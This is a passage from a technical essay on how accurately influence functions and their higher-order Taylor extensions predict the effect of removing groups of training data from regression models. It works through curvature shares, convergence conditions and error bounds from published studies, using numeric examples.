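For other losses, C = αH makes the first-order term equal to the Newton estimate, so it has the same weakness. In the earlier logistic regression with 900 positive and 100 negative labels, all points have the same curvature, so removing half of the positives gives C = αH with α = 0.45. The first-order estimate is −0.909, against a true change of −0.693. Since Mv = αv, the second-order correction without the T term is zero, and the estimate stays 31% too large. Restoring the T term adds 0.331 and gives −0.579, which is 17% too small. The third derivative therefore supplies the whole second-order correction in this example, although Basu and colleagues say that their experiments with the cross-entropy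 loss, which logistic regression uses, suggest that it can approximately be ignored.

### Where fixing the total makes the series diverge

With squared loss there is no T term at any order, and matching higher powers of t gives a simple recursion:

uⱼ₊₁ = (M − αI)uⱼ / (1 − α).

In a direction where the group's curvature share is s, each term is therefore the previous one multiplied by (s − α)/(1 − α), compared with s on the ordinary path. When the new series converges, its sum is v/(1 − s), which is the exact refit.

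If s is above α, the ratio is positive and always smaller than s, so the new path converges faster. If s is below α, the ratio is negative, the terms alternate in sign, and their size shrinks only if α − s < 1 − α. The condition for convergence, on top of s < 1, is therefore

s > 2α − 1.

Below α = 0.5, this condition excludes nothing, because s cannot be negative. At α = 0.6, every direction that the group's removal affects must have a curvature share above 0.2, and at α = 0.9 the threshold is 0.8. With α = 0.6 and s = 0.1, the ratio is −0.5/0.4 = −1.25, so the series diverges. The ordinary series has a ratio of 0.1 in the same case and converges quickly.

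A simple example produces those numbers. Suppose a model fits one average to 40 film ratings and another to 60 book ratings, and someone removes 60 of the 100 ratings, 4 for films and 56 for books. The film average was 5, and the four removed film ratings average 9.5. The remaining 36 therefore average 4.5, so the true change in the film average is −0.5.

| Estimated change in the film average | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
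|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary path | −0.450 | −0.495 | −0.4995 | −0.49995 |
| Total weight fixed | −1.125 | +0.281 | −1.477 | +0.721 |

Basu and colleagues' second-order estimate has the wrong sign here exactly when s is below 2α − 1, which is also the condition under which convergence fails.

With the whole dataset's total weight held at 100, the films' combined weight is 40 + 50t, rising from 40 to 90 along the path because the 36 kept film ratings each end at 2.5. A power series around t = 0 that converges at t = 1 must also converge for every t between −1 and 1. Negative values of t add weight to the group and take it from the kept points. At t = −0.8 the films' total weight is zero and their average is undefined, so the series cannot converge beyond |t| = 0.8, which rules out t = 1. The ordinary path avoids this problem because it never takes weight from the kept points.

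For the book average, the fixed-total path converges faster under the same removal. The group includes 56 of the 60 book ratings, a share of 0.933. The ordinary series takes 67 orders to come within 1% of the true change, and the fixed-total series takes 26. Neither is practical, but the better path can depend on the coefficient of interest, even within one model and one removal.

In general, the new path converges faster when s > α/(2 − α). This threshold is 0.14 for removing a quarter of the data and 0.43 for removing 60%. A group whose share of the curvature roughly matches its share of the data is well above the threshold.

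### The experiments of 2019 and 2020

Basu and colleagues tested the estimate by refitting models without the group and comparing the predicted and actual changes in the loss on a misclassified test point. They measured agreement with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the predicted and actual changes lie exactly on an upward-sloping line.

The main experiments used logistic regression on MNIST and on a synthetic dataset of 10,000 points with five features and two classes drawn from overlapping Gaussian distributions. Random groups of between 1.6% and 60% of the training data were removed from each. On MNIST, the experiment used 500 groups of each size and was repeated ten times. The second-order estimate correlated better with retraining than the first-order estimate did on both datasets, especially for large groups. On MNIST, the gain was almost always above 40% when more than 36%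 of the data was removed, and above 55% when half was removed. On Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, the improvement was also larger for groups that exceeded a third of the data.

They also tried coherent groups on MNIST, each with 100 to 3,500 images from a single digit class. According to the published version's abstract, the second-order estimate improved the correlation for linear models across group types and sizes. The largest coherent group is only about 6% of the training set, so the results for removing a third or more of the data come only from random groups.

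Because these results are correlations, they can't measure the clearest benefit of the fixed-total path, which is getting the size of the effect right. At a given group size, the factor 1/(1 − α) scales every group's prediction equally, which leaves the correlation unchanged. All of the improvement must therefore come from the second-order term.

The baseline is also surprisingly weak. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so a 55% improvement implies that the first-order estimates had a correlation of at most 0.65. Choi and colleagues removed random groups of 30% of the training data from a different logistic regression and found that the plain sum ranked the groups accurately, although they compared it with a damped substitute for retraining. I expect random groups to be the easy case for a first-order ranking, so the size of the MNIST gain may be partly due to the particular test points or the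 fitting procedure.

Basu and colleagues trained a neural network with two hidden layers on MNIST. They added 0.01 to the diagonal of its Hessian because the loss of such a network can have negative curvature in some directions. Both estimates were far too small across group sizes, and the second-order term improved the correlation only marginally.

To find out why, the researchers split the influence into contributions from each eigenvector of the Hessian, using a 27-parameter network and a 15-parameter logistic regression on Iris. The contributions were far smaller in the network, and the researchers took this to explain its low influence scores. But the paper defines each contribution as a signed average over all the training points. The training gradients sum to zero at an unpenalised minimum, so that average should be close to zero for any well-fitted model, whether or not its influence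 scores are accurate.

*Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging* (2021), by another group, reports a similar split between model types. It used the estimates to find subsets of training data that make a classifier biased. On credit records for 1,000 people, the second-order estimate was closer to retraining than the first-order estimate, this time measured by the size of the error. On income data with a small neural network, the second-order estimate greatly underestimated the effect. The paper prints the second-order formula with the signs for adding weight, as in Theorem 1. Heo and colleagues later compared estimates on groups of similar points and found the second-order correction unstable.

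## The largest error: the curvature removed with the group

For large groups, the curvature removed with the group is usually the main reason why the influence estimate misses the refit. The split that Koh and colleagues make at the Newton estimate, (H − C)⁻¹g, separates this error from the rest:

actual effect − influence estimate = (actual effect − Newton estimate) + (Newton estimate − influence estimate).

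Here, "curvature gap" means the difference between the Newton and influence estimates, and "refit gap" means the difference between the refit and the Newton estimate.

In the earlier logistic regression with 500 positive and 500 negative labels, removing half of the positives gives a curvature gap of −0.167 and a refit gap of −0.026, so the removed curvature accounts for 86% of the error. With 900 positives and 100 negatives, the curvature gap is −0.409 and the refit gap is +0.216, so the two partly cancel.

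### A bound on the refit gap

Proposition 1 of Koh and colleagues limits the size of the refit gap to

n k² C_f C_H C_ℓ² / (σ_min + λ)³.

C_ℓ is the largest gradient norm of any training point at the original fit, C_f is the steepest slope of the target, and σ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian before adding the penalty. C_H limits how fast one point's Hessian can change with the parameters. For squared loss C_H is zero, so the refit gap is zero too.

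The proof follows the standard analysis of Newton's method. The vector g is a sum of k gradients, so the Newton step has length at most kC_ℓ/(σ_min + λ). If the Hessian were constant, the step would end exactly at the minimum. Because the Hessian changes along the step, a gradient of length at most ½nC_H times the squared step length remains. If the remaining gradient has length r, the minimum is at most 2r/(σ_min + λ) away, and the target changes by at most C_f times that distance.

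The last step requires a lower limit on the curvature of the kept points' loss, but σ_min comes from the full data at the original fit. Removing the group and moving the parameters can each lower that curvature, so the inequality can fail as printed. The balanced logistic regression with a negligible penalty has n = 1,000, σ_min = 250, C_ℓ = ½, C_f = 1 and C_H = 0.096. Removing half of the positives gives a bound of 0.096, above the true gap of 0.026. Removing 90% of them gives a bound of 0.31, but the true gap is 0.67. The kept points' curvature falls to 45.5 at that refit, and using 45.5 in place of 250 restores the inequality but raises the bound to about 52.

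Rubinstein and Hopkins state the bound in terms of the kept points' curvature, taken over all parameter values. In logistic regression, only the penalty guarantees curvature everywhere, so the bound has λ³ in its denominator. They point out that penalties tuned for test performance are so small that the bound does not converge as n grows, even when k is fixed.

A more favourable assumption is that the kept points' curvature is at least cn everywhere between the original fit and the refit, for some constant c. With k = αn, the bound becomes

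n(αn)² C_f C_H C_ℓ² / (cn)³ = α² C_f C_H C_ℓ² / c³.

The powers of n cancel, so if the constants stay fixed, the bound tends to a constant of order α² as n grows. For a single point (k = 1), it falls like 1/n². In the logistic example, the error itself also stays constant, which the upper bound alone does not prove. Multiplying every count by 1,000 changes none of the estimates, so the refit gap is still −0.026 with a million points.

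### Curvature share and the error matrix

In a direction u, the group's curvature share can be written as

uᵀCu / uᵀHu,

where H includes the penalty. For convex losses it lies between 0 and 1. In any one direction, the shares of all the training points and the penalty add up to 1. If someone splits the data into ten equal groups, their average share in that direction is therefore at most 0.1, and one group can have a much larger share only if others have less.

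Suppose that the influence estimate v points in a direction where Cv = aHv, so the curvature share is a. Then (H − C)v = (1 − a)Hv. Since g = Hv, the Newton estimate is

(H − C)⁻¹g = v/(1 − a).

The influence estimate is too small by a factor of 1/(1 − a). For squared loss, the same factor applies to the refit. A general v is a mixture of such directions, each with its own share and factor.

Proposition 2 of Koh and colleagues collects these factors in an error matrix,

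D = (I − H^(−½) C H^(−½))⁻¹ − I,

where H^(−½) is the symmetric matrix whose square is H⁻¹. The product H^(−½)CH^(−½) has the same eigenvalues as the earlier matrix M = H⁻¹C, and these are the curvature shares. A share s gives D an eigenvalue of s/(1 − s), which is 0.11 for a share of 0.1, 1 for a share of 0.5 and 19 for a share of 0.95. With u now standing for the Newton estimate, the curvature gap in a target f is

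∇fᵀ H^(−½) D H^(−½) g + ½uᵀ∇²f u + R.

The middle term comes from the curvature of the target, and R contains the target's third derivative. Both are zero when the target is linear in the parameters.

Koh and colleagues prove that the eigenvalues of D lie between 0 and σ_max/λ, where σ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian without the penalty. Raising λ adds to H but not to C, so it lowers every share and brings the influence estimate closer to the Newton estimate.

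The proposition also suggests why the curvature gap is usually the larger error for large groups. The curvature gap is s/(1 − s) times the influence estimate, however little the parameters move. The refit gap comes from changes in the Hessian as the parameters move, so it shrinks roughly with the square of the movement. When n is much larger than the number of parameters, removing a large random group moves the parameters very little, but the group's share of the curvature is close to α in every direction. The refit gap is then negligible, while the curvature gap is still about α/(1 − α) times the influence estimate.

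Removing a coherent group can move the parameters a long way, so the gap between the Newton estimate and an actual refit may matter too. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, the Newton estimate matched refits closely, but less so on one of the four datasets they compared, a set of hospital records.

### A rare feature

Like the earlier pair of identical points, the carriers of a rare feature can be a small part of the data and still supply almost all of the curvature in one direction. Suppose a linear model with squared loss is trained on 1,000 points, of which 100 have the value 1 for some feature and the rest have the value 0. Suppose also that these 100 carriers have no other non-zero features, so the feature's coefficient depends on nothing else. Each carrier then contributes a curvature of 1, and the other points contribute none.

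Now remove 95 of the carriers. That is 9.5% of the data, but its curvature share is 95/(100 + λ), and the factor 1/(1 − a) works out as (100 + λ)/(5 + λ). If the labels of the 95 average 2 and those of the remaining five average 1, the numbers are:

| Penalty λ | Curvature share | Original coefficient | Refitted coefficient | Influence estimate | Actual effect | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
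| 0 | 0.950 | 1.950 | 1.000 | −0.0475 | −0.950 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.864 | 1.773 | 0.333 | −0.196 | −1.439 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 0.475 | 0.975 | 0.048 | −0.487 | −0.927 | 1.9 |

Without a penalty, the coefficient is the average label of the carriers. The 95 removed points make up nearly all of the carriers, so the original average of 1.95 is close to their labels. Their gradients are therefore almost zero, and the predicted change is tiny. After the removal, only the other five points determine the coefficient.

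Removing a random half of the data causes a much smaller error, even though it removes many more points. It takes out about 50 of the carriers, so without a penalty the factor is about 2. Roughly 95% of random halves contain between 41 and 59 carriers, so the factor mostly stays between 1.7 and 2.4.

Even small groups that are not coherent have large shares when a model has nearly as many parameters as data points. In linear and logistic regression, each point contributes curvature in only one direction, so k points have at most k non-zero shares. Without a penalty, the shares of a typical group of k points add up to about kd/n, where d is the number of parameters. If k is smaller than d, the non-zero shares therefore average about d/n. With 1,000 points and 500 parameters, removing 50 typical points removes 5% of the data but about half of the curvature in the affected directions.

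Rubinstein and Hopkins found this dependence on d/n in experiments with film reviews described by 512 features. The influence estimate was accurate when reviews far outnumbered features, and it got worse as they reduced the number of reviews. On photographs of dogs and fish, with more features than images, the estimate was accurate only under a strong penalty.

### The experiments of 2019

Most earlier tests of influence functions removed single points. Koh and colleagues trained logistic regressions on five datasets, using the multi-class version for MNIST's ten digits, and chose the penalty by cross-validation.

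| Dataset | Task | Training points | Features | Penalty λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | predict hospital readmission | 20,000 | 127 | 4.4 |
| Enron | detect spam | 4,137 | 3,289 | 4.1 |
| Dogfish | tell dogs from fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 40 |
| MNIST | recognise handwritten digits | 55,000 | 784 | 55 |
| CDR | decide whether a text links a chemical to a disease | 24,177 | 328 | 2.4 |

Koh and colleagues built 1,700 groups for each dataset (slightly fewer for MNIST), ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the training points. They wanted the influence estimate to be as inaccurate as possible, so they made most groups coherent. Some groups shared a feature value, and others came from clusters of similar features or similar gradients. They also drew random groups, either from one class or from all the data. The remaining 1,200 groups consisted of points with strongly positive or strongly negative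 influence on the loss at one of six test points. For every group, they refitted the model without it and measured the change in a test prediction, a test loss and the group's own total loss (the self-loss).

The influence estimates often differed greatly in size from the actual effects, but they ranked the groups well. The Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings and equals 1 when they match exactly, was between 0.89 and 0.99 for every dataset and target. The estimates were generally too small, except for groups whose removal was predicted to lower a test loss. For those groups, the upward curvature of the test loss counteracts the predicted fall and can outweigh the effect of the removed curvature.

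Calculating the test loss directly at the predicted parameters reduced this error, but it barely helped with the self-loss, where the Newton estimate was clearly better. Correlations generally rose with the penalty, as expected from the error matrix.

The design probably makes these correlations easier to achieve than they look. The groups differ a hundredfold in size, and about 70% of them come from the two extremes of the influence ranking. When predicted effects are this spread out, an error factor that varies between 1 and 3 changes few ranks. Koh and colleagues mixed strongly and weakly influential small groups to separate size from average influence, but a correlation pooled over all sizes doesn't measure how well the estimate ranks groups of equal size.

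### Labelling functions and crowdworkers

Koh and colleagues also studied groups that arise naturally. The labels in the CDR dataset came from 28 labelling functions, small programs that each assign a fixed label to some texts and leave the rest unlabelled. When several functions labelled the same text, the dataset held one copy per function, each with a fraction of the weight, and removing a function removed only its own copies.

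The predicted and actual effects of removing a labelling function had a Spearman correlation of 1. Functions that labelled more texts had more influence, but more accurate functions did not. This is partly because each function gives only positive or only negative labels, so removing a large one changes the class balance and shifts the model towards the other class. That shift helps on test examples of that class and hurts on the rest.

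The second case was MultiNLI, a set of 392,702 sentence pairs in which 380 crowdworkers had written the second sentence. The model classified each pair as agreeing, contradictory or neither. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing a worker's examples was lower, between 0.77 and 0.86 depending on the genre. The number of examples a worker had written did not predict their influence.

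One worker had written about 35,000 examples, or 9% of the data. Koh and colleagues report that refitting without them worsened overall test performance, but in their appendix they describe the same worker's examples as lowering performance in many genres. These accounts are hard to reconcile, so this case is weak evidence about whether the worker's examples helped. The model was also poor, with a test accuracy of 50.4% on a three-way choice.

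### Is the influence estimate a lower bound?

If the estimate were always too small, it would still be useful as a guaranteed minimum. The best case for this is the self-loss. The gradient of the self-loss is g itself, so the part of the curvature gap that contains D is gᵀH^(−½)DH^(−½)g. This cannot be negative, because D has no negative eigenvalues. The group's own curvature adds another non-negative term. Proposition 3 of Koh and colleagues therefore gives, apart from a term in the third derivative of the loss,

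influence estimate ≤ Newton estimate ≤ (1 + 3σ_max/2λ + σ_max²/2λ²) × influence estimate.

Koh and colleagues use this to explain why influence functions tend to underestimate the error in leave-one-out cross-validation, which refits a model without each point in turn and tests it on that point.

For squared loss, both inequalities also hold for the refit, but the range can be very wide. In the rare-feature example without a penalty, the influence estimate of the rise in self-loss for the 95 removed points is 0.226. The actual rise is 47.4, or 210 times as much. The coefficient moves 20 times as far as predicted, and the squared loss magnifies the difference.

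For a test prediction, Koh and colleagues obtain a similar guarantee only when the group consists of k identical copies of one point. If each copy has leverage h, its share of the curvature in its own direction, then

Newton estimate = influence estimate / (1 − kh).

The factor lies between 1 and 1 + σ_max/λ. Hu and colleagues prove a matching result for least squares, where removing c copies has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of removing one. Suppose the 95 removed carriers in the rare-feature example all have the label 2. Without a penalty, h = 0.01, so removing all 95 has 1,881 times the effect of removing one.

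Both guarantees from Koh and colleagues compare the influence estimate with the Newton estimate. They hold for the refit only up to terms of order 1/λ³, and when the penalty is small, those terms can reverse the conclusion even for identical copies. One example is a logistic regression with one coefficient, no intercept and almost no penalty. Its training data are 100 points with feature value 1, of which 95 are positive, and 50 identical positive points with feature value 0.2. The fitted coefficient is 3.95. Refitting without the 50 copies lowers it to log(95/5) = 2.94, a change of −1.01.

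The influence estimate of that change is −1.37, which is 36% too *large*, and the Newton estimate of −1.69 is worse. The copies have small feature values, so they contribute only 19% of the curvature. As in the logistic regression with 900 positives, removing them makes the model less confident, which raises the kept points' curvature. The influence estimate is often a lower bound on real data, but it is not guaranteed to be one.

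### When the ranking fails

The error matrix multiplies each component of the influence estimate by a different factor, so a large factor on one component can change the sign of a prediction that depends on several.

Suppose the other 900 points in the rare-feature example have a second feature, also with value 1. Without a penalty, each coefficient is the average label of the points that have its feature. We remove the same 95 points as before, plus 45 of the 900 whose labels average 2 below the mean label of the 900. The influence estimates are −0.0475 for the change in the first coefficient and +0.1 for the second, so the prediction for a test point with both features should rise by 0.0525. The coefficients actually change by −0.95 and +0.105, so the prediction falls by 0.845.

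In the same model, the predicted effects can put two groups in the wrong order. Removing only the 95 carriers has a predicted effect of −0.0475 on that test point. Removing 100 of the other points, with labels that average 0.9 above their mean, has a predicted effect of −0.1, about twice as large. The actual effects are −0.95 and −0.1125, so removing the carriers has about eight times the effect of removing the other group.

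Koh and colleagues built synthetic datasets on which the influence estimate fails in both of these ways. To produce sign reversals, they drew 120 points in 60 dimensions from two overlapping classes and set λ to 0.001. They then picked the 120 pairs of points for which the influence and Newton estimates of the parameter change differed most in direction, and solved for a test point at which the two predictions were nearly uncorrelated. For some pairs the predictions had opposite signs, although removing a pair takes out only 1.7% of the data. Because they chose both the pairs and the test point to make the estimates disagree, the result proves that reversals are possible but doesn't measure how common they are.

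The dataset that breaks the correlation has repeated points along two perpendicular axes, and each removed group contains copies of only one point. The points' distances from the origin are chosen so that the error factor grows quickly on one axis and slowly on the other. When the influence and Newton estimates are plotted against each other, they fall along two separate lines, so a small influence estimate does not imply a small Newton estimate.

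Influence estimates can rank groups incorrectly on real data too. Rubinstein and Hopkins removed groups of between 0.1% and 5% from five datasets for image, text and audio classification, two of which Koh and colleagues had also used. The influence estimate was usually too small. On 9,600 images of cats and dogs, it also ordered the groups incorrectly, because the relationship between predicted and actual effects varied greatly with how the groups were chosen.

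Heo and colleagues tested groups of similar points on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to neural networks. The correlation between the summed influence and the effect of full retraining ranged from strong on MNIST to nearly zero on the harder combinations. The weak correlations may be partly because their target was the average loss on held-out data. Hu and colleagues point out that if the target is the training loss, its gradient at the fit is zero and every point gets a score of zero. An average held-out loss is likely to be close to its minimum as well, so its gradient and the linear estimate would both be small.

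Predictions that rank groups well can also have errors in size that a single correction factor doesn't fix. In their test on random 30% removals from Dogfish, Choi and colleagues first multiplied each group's predicted parameter change by one coefficient, chosen to account for the removed curvature. Splitting each group into two clusters with separate coefficients raised the median R² from 0.891 to 0.945. (R² is 1 when predictions match the reference in both size and order. The reference here is the damped substitute for retraining.) We would expect this improvement if curvature shares differ between directions even in random groups.

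The estimate can be least reliable for small demographic groups, because such a group may supply most of the curvature in the direction of its own features. This matters for work on fairness, which often concerns minorities. A NeurIPS reviewer of Koh and colleagues called the correlation "an important result and validation" for using influence functions in such work.

### Why does it work so often on real data?

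Koh and colleagues' guarantees are far too weak to explain their experiments. The penalties were small compared with σ_max, so the theory allows a very wide range of error factors, yet the points in their self-loss plots lie close to a single curve. They left the reason as an open question.

Rubinstein and Hopkins partly explain why the summed estimate is too small but still ranks groups correctly. The single-point error factor is about 1/(1 − h) for a point with leverage h and is never below 1, so the effect is underestimated. If most points have a similar factor, the summed estimate is off by roughly the same proportion for every group, and the ranking of the groups doesn't change.

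This explanation fits models with many features and small removed groups. It doesn't hold in general for large coherent groups, because single-point factors don't include the curvature lost when the members are removed together. In the rare-feature example, each carrier has a factor of 1.01, while the group of 95 has a factor of 20.

The penalty may also reduce the error more than the theoretical guarantees imply. In a direction where all the data together supply curvature c, no group's share can exceed c/(c + λ), so the error factor is at most 1 + c/λ. The guarantees replace c with σ_max, the largest curvature in any direction, but c is much smaller for rare features. Suppose a word appears in only 20 of the Enron emails, with a feature value of 1 in each. Each email contributes at most ¼ to the curvature, so c is at most 5. Considering the word's coefficient alone, with λ = 4.1, removing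 all 20 emails gives a factor of at most 2.2. The factor can reach 20 only in a direction where the data supply far more curvature than the penalty does and one group supplies nearly all of the data's curvature.

No one has yet explained why real groups of up to a quarter of the data so rarely meet both conditions. Calculating the curvature shares of the groups in these experiments would test this directly. If the shares are similar across groups, the good rankings follow from the algebra. If they vary widely, something about the gradients or the chosen targets must be preserving the rankings.

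## When the series stays well defined as the sample grows

More data does not necessarily improve the Taylor series. The path of fitted parameters may never reach a refit, or it may reach one smoothly while the series diverges at t = 1. Even if the series converges, a fixed-order truncation may remain just as inaccurate as n grows.

### Where the weight path can break

With convex losses, the path can break only at its very end. The Hessian along the path can be split as

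∇²F − t∇²G = (1 − t)∇²F + t(∇²F − ∇²G).

The last bracket is the curvature of the kept points and the penalty, which is never negative. So if the full loss curves upward in every direction, the reweighted loss does too for every t below 1. If the losses are also bounded below, as squared and logistic losses are, a minimum exists for every t below 1, because even a small weight on the removed points keeps the parameters finite. At t = 1 the removed points have no weight, but the path is still smooth from t = 0 through t = 1 if the kept points and the penalty determine a single finite refit with positive curvature around it.

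For squared loss, this is also enough for the series to converge, because all the curvature shares are then below 1. For other losses it is not enough. Suppose the kept points have total loss cosh θ + θ and the removed group has loss −2θ. Both are convex, and the path satisfies sinh θ = 1 − 2t, a smooth curve from 0.881 to −0.881. The actual effect is −1.763. The influence estimate is −1.414, order 3 gives −2.357, order 7 gives −0.980 and order 11 gives −3.371, and the swings keep growing at higher orders.

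As in the logistic example, the nearest point where the path breaks down limits convergence, but here that point is not on the real line. The path breaks down at the complex values t = ½ ± ½i, which are about 0.71 from zero. The removed group contributes no curvature in this example, so a low curvature share does not guarantee convergence.

### The assumptions behind the error bound

In their two papers, Giordano and colleagues bound the error after a fixed number of terms and do not address whether the series converges. They work with averages, dividing the summed loss by n. Their assumptions fall into five groups.

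The higher-order paper by Giordano and colleagues assumes that a solution exists for all weights on the line from the original weights to the new ones, and slightly to either side of it. It also fixes a region of parameter space that contains those solutions and everything between them. The first-order paper assumes a compact region from the start. Both papers require θ̂ to be an actual solution, which is easy to get wrong in practice. In a gene-expression model with about 39,000 parameters, Giordano and colleagues found that some standard optimisers stopped at points with fairly large gradients, where the estimates matched refitting poorly.

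For order j, each point's gradient must have j + 1 continuous derivatives, so its loss must have j + 2. Squared and logistic losses have derivatives of every order.

The curvature must be bounded away from zero, meaning that the smallest eigenvalue of the average full-data Hessian is at least some μ > 0 throughout the region, not only at θ̂. For a result about growing n, the same μ must work for every n.

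The derivatives of the average loss must stay bounded, but the gradients at single points can be any size. With squared loss and normally distributed data, for example, the largest gradient in the sample grows without limit as n grows, while the mean squared gradient converges. Much of the older theory made the stronger assumption that every gradient is bounded.

**Small set complexity.** Let δ₀ be the largest change that the removal makes to the average gradient anywhere in the region, δ₁ the largest change to the average Hessian, and so on for higher derivatives. The set complexity δ is the largest of these. The penalty cancels out of every change because the removal doesn't affect it.

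The middle three assumptions concern the model and the full dataset. The first-order paper proves that, for independent draws from one distribution, its versions of these assumptions hold with probability approaching 1 as n grows, provided that second moments are finite and the expected Hessian is invertible throughout the region. Set complexity, however, depends on which points are removed, and its size determines whether the estimate is accurate.

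### How δ turns into an error bound

One more condition, which the higher-order paper calls Condition 1, keeps the Hessian invertible along the path. If L bounds how fast the average Hessian changes as the parameters move, the condition is

δ₁/μ + Lδ₀/μ² ≤ ρ, for some fixed ρ < 1.

The first term accounts for the curvature lost when the group is removed, and the second accounts for the change in curvature as the parameters move. (The paper uses M₃ for L. This looks like a slip, because the Hessian's rate of change is M₂ in the paper's numbering, and M₃ is not defined for a first-order estimate.) Under the condition, the smallest curvature along the path is at least μ′ = (1 − ρ)μ.

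The velocity along the path is then at most δ₀/μ′, since it is an inverse Hessian times a gradient shift. The second derivative is at most

2δ₁δ₀/μ′² + (M₂ + δ₂)δ₀²/μ′³.

Every term contains two factors of δ. Each further differentiation adds another, because it acts either on a weight, which gives a δ directly, or on the parameters, which gives a path derivative that already contains a δ. The derivative of order j + 1 is therefore of order δ^(j+1), and by Taylor's theorem so is the error after j terms. The first-order paper obtains the same δ² error for the influence estimate by a different argument, with explicit constants.

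Giordano and colleagues point out that predicting no change already gives an error of order δ. The theorem is useful because the influence estimate has an error of order δ², and each higher order of the series multiplies the order of the error by another δ. If δ does not shrink as the sample grows, more data does not make the estimate more accurate.

### Three ways for the group to grow

Suppose the gradients and their derivatives are bounded and μ stays fixed. The average gradient then shifts by at most k/n times the largest gradient, so the behavior of the series depends on how k grows with n. The relative errors below are for groups whose effect is of order δ₀, the largest size the bound allows.

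| Removed group | Gradient shift δ₀ | Hessian shift δ₁ | Error after j terms | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed k | 1/n | 1/n | n^−(j+1) | n^−j |
| k = √n | 1/√n | 1/√n | n^−(j+1)/2 | n^−j/2 |
| k = αn, coherent | constant | constant | constant | constant |
| k = αn, random | 1/√n | constant | 1/√n | constant |

The first-order paper settles the case where k is fixed. If the gradients are unbounded but have a finite mean square, the largest one can grow as fast as √n. The bound on δ then weakens from 1/n to 1/√n, and the error bound for the influence estimate weakens from 1/n² to 1/n. The higher-order paper makes the same distinction for removing single points. With unbounded gradients, the slower rate holds for all n possible removals at once, but a fixed number of randomly chosen removals still gets the faster rate with high probability, because a random choice rarely includes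 the extreme points.

If k grows more slowly than n, the estimate is still consistent, even for the least favourable group. It is enough for the gradients to have a finite mean square, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the gradient shift by √(k/n) times the root-mean-square gradient. With bounded gradients, the error of the influence estimate is of order (k/n)². The fit has sampling noise of order 1/√n, so the error becomes negligible by comparison if k grows more slowly than n^(3/4), which is about 32,000 for a million points.

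If the removed points are a constant fraction α of the data and form a coherent group, meaning their average gradient differs from zero, then δ₀ is α times the size of that average at every n. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the estimate is consistent, and in general it isn't. In the intercept-only logistic regression with half of the positives removed, the estimate is −0.5 and the actual effect is −0.693 at every sample size.

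When the removed group is a random, constant fraction α of the data, its average gradient at θ̂ differs from zero only by chance, so the gradient shift there is about √(α(1 − α)/n) times the spread of the gradients. (δ₀ is a maximum over the whole region, so it shrinks this fast only if the region also shrinks around θ̂, which it can do because the path gets shorter.) The removal still takes away about a fraction α of the Hessian. The term 2δ₁δ₀/μ′² in the bound on the second derivative therefore falls like 1/√n, at the same rate as the effect itself.

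The sample mean already showed this pattern. When we remove a random fifth of the data, the absolute error vanishes as n grows, but the relative error stays at 20%.

Whether that matters depends on the use. Five-fold cross-validation removes random fifths of the data to estimate how much the held-out error exceeds the training error. For a mean with squared loss, evaluating the held-out loss at the influence estimate recovers 78% of that excess at any sample size. The excess is tiny when n is large, so the shortfall barely changes the total error, but it is a substantial part of the correction that cross-validation is used to obtain.

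The higher-order paper leaves k-fold cross-validation for future work. Wilson, Kasy and Mackey (2020) cover it in *Approximate Cross-validation* by treating each fold as a single data point. Their bound on the error in the cross-validation score is of order 1/n², but n is then the number of folds, so with five folds 1/n² is 1/25 however many points each fold contains. More data can tighten the bound only through its constants, which include the gradients of the folds.

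The gene-expression application in the first-order paper is closer to this regime than to leaving out one point in a million. The data had 14 time points, so leaving one out removed about 7% of the observations. The influence estimate was lower than the exact cross-validation estimate, but the gap was no larger than the gap between exact cross-validation and the test error.

### Condition 1 is stricter than it needs to be

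Suppose a squared-loss model has two parameters and an average Hessian with eigenvalues 1 and 0.1. Removing a large random group reduces the curvature in each direction by a fraction α. The influence estimate is therefore too small by a factor of 1/(1 − α), and the series converges for any α below 1.

Condition 1 limits α much more tightly. L is zero, μ is 0.1, and the Hessian shift has size 1.005α in the higher-order paper's norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries). The condition becomes 10.05α < 1, so α must be below about 0.1. The first-order paper's version, which uses a different norm and fixes ρ at ½, requires α below about 0.045.

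The condition compares the largest loss of curvature in any direction with the smallest curvature in any direction, even when the two directions are unrelated. It also depends on the features' units. Multiplying the second feature by √10 makes both eigenvalues 1 and raises the limit on α to 0.71, although the refitted model makes the same predictions as before. The curvature share doesn't change with the units because it compares the loss of curvature in each direction with the total curvature in that same direction.

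In the balanced logistic regression, the left-hand side of Condition 1 is 0.53 when half of the positives are removed, so the condition holds. The left-hand side passes 1 when about 64% are removed and reaches 7.1 at 90%, where the series still converges, though slowly. Failure of the condition is therefore weak evidence that the series diverges. In the cosh example, the left-hand side is 2 and the series does diverge.

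### Logistic regression: when there is no refit

Logistic regression has a finite fit only if the classes overlap. If some hyperplane puts every positive on one side and every negative on the other, scaling up the coefficients always lowers the loss. The loss then approaches zero without reaching it, as *Condition Number Analysis of Logistic Regression* (2018) sets out. There is also no finite fit if some points lie exactly on the hyperplane and the rest are on the correct sides.

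Removing data can destroy the overlap between classes even when every estimate of the change looks normal. For example, suppose a logistic regression has one coefficient, no intercept and no penalty, and is fitted to 100 points. Each point has a feature value of 1 or −1, and the sign of the feature matches the label for 99 of them. The fitted coefficient is log 99, or 4.60. If the one mismatched point is removed, the influence estimate of the change is 1.00 and the Newton estimate is 1.01, but the refitted coefficient diverges to infinity because the feature now separates the classes perfectly.

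The usual diagnostics don't reveal that the refit does not exist. The group makes up 1% of the data and 1% of the curvature, and the influence and Newton estimates agree to within 1%. The order-j estimate, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/j, is finite at every order and takes 83 orders to pass 5. A larger sample doesn't help. With a million points and one mismatch, the influence estimate is still exactly 1, and the refit still does not exist. This is the fixed-k regime, where the theory's guarantees are strongest. They fail here because the average curvature at the fit falls like 1/n, so no single μ works for every n, and because there is no solution at the end of the path.

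Christmann and Rousseeuw (1999), in *Measuring overlap in logistic regression*, define a dataset's overlap as the number of points one would have to remove before the fit no longer exists, and they report that this number is often quite small. The points that supply the overlap tend to look like outliers or labelling errors, so removing points to clean a dataset is particularly risky.

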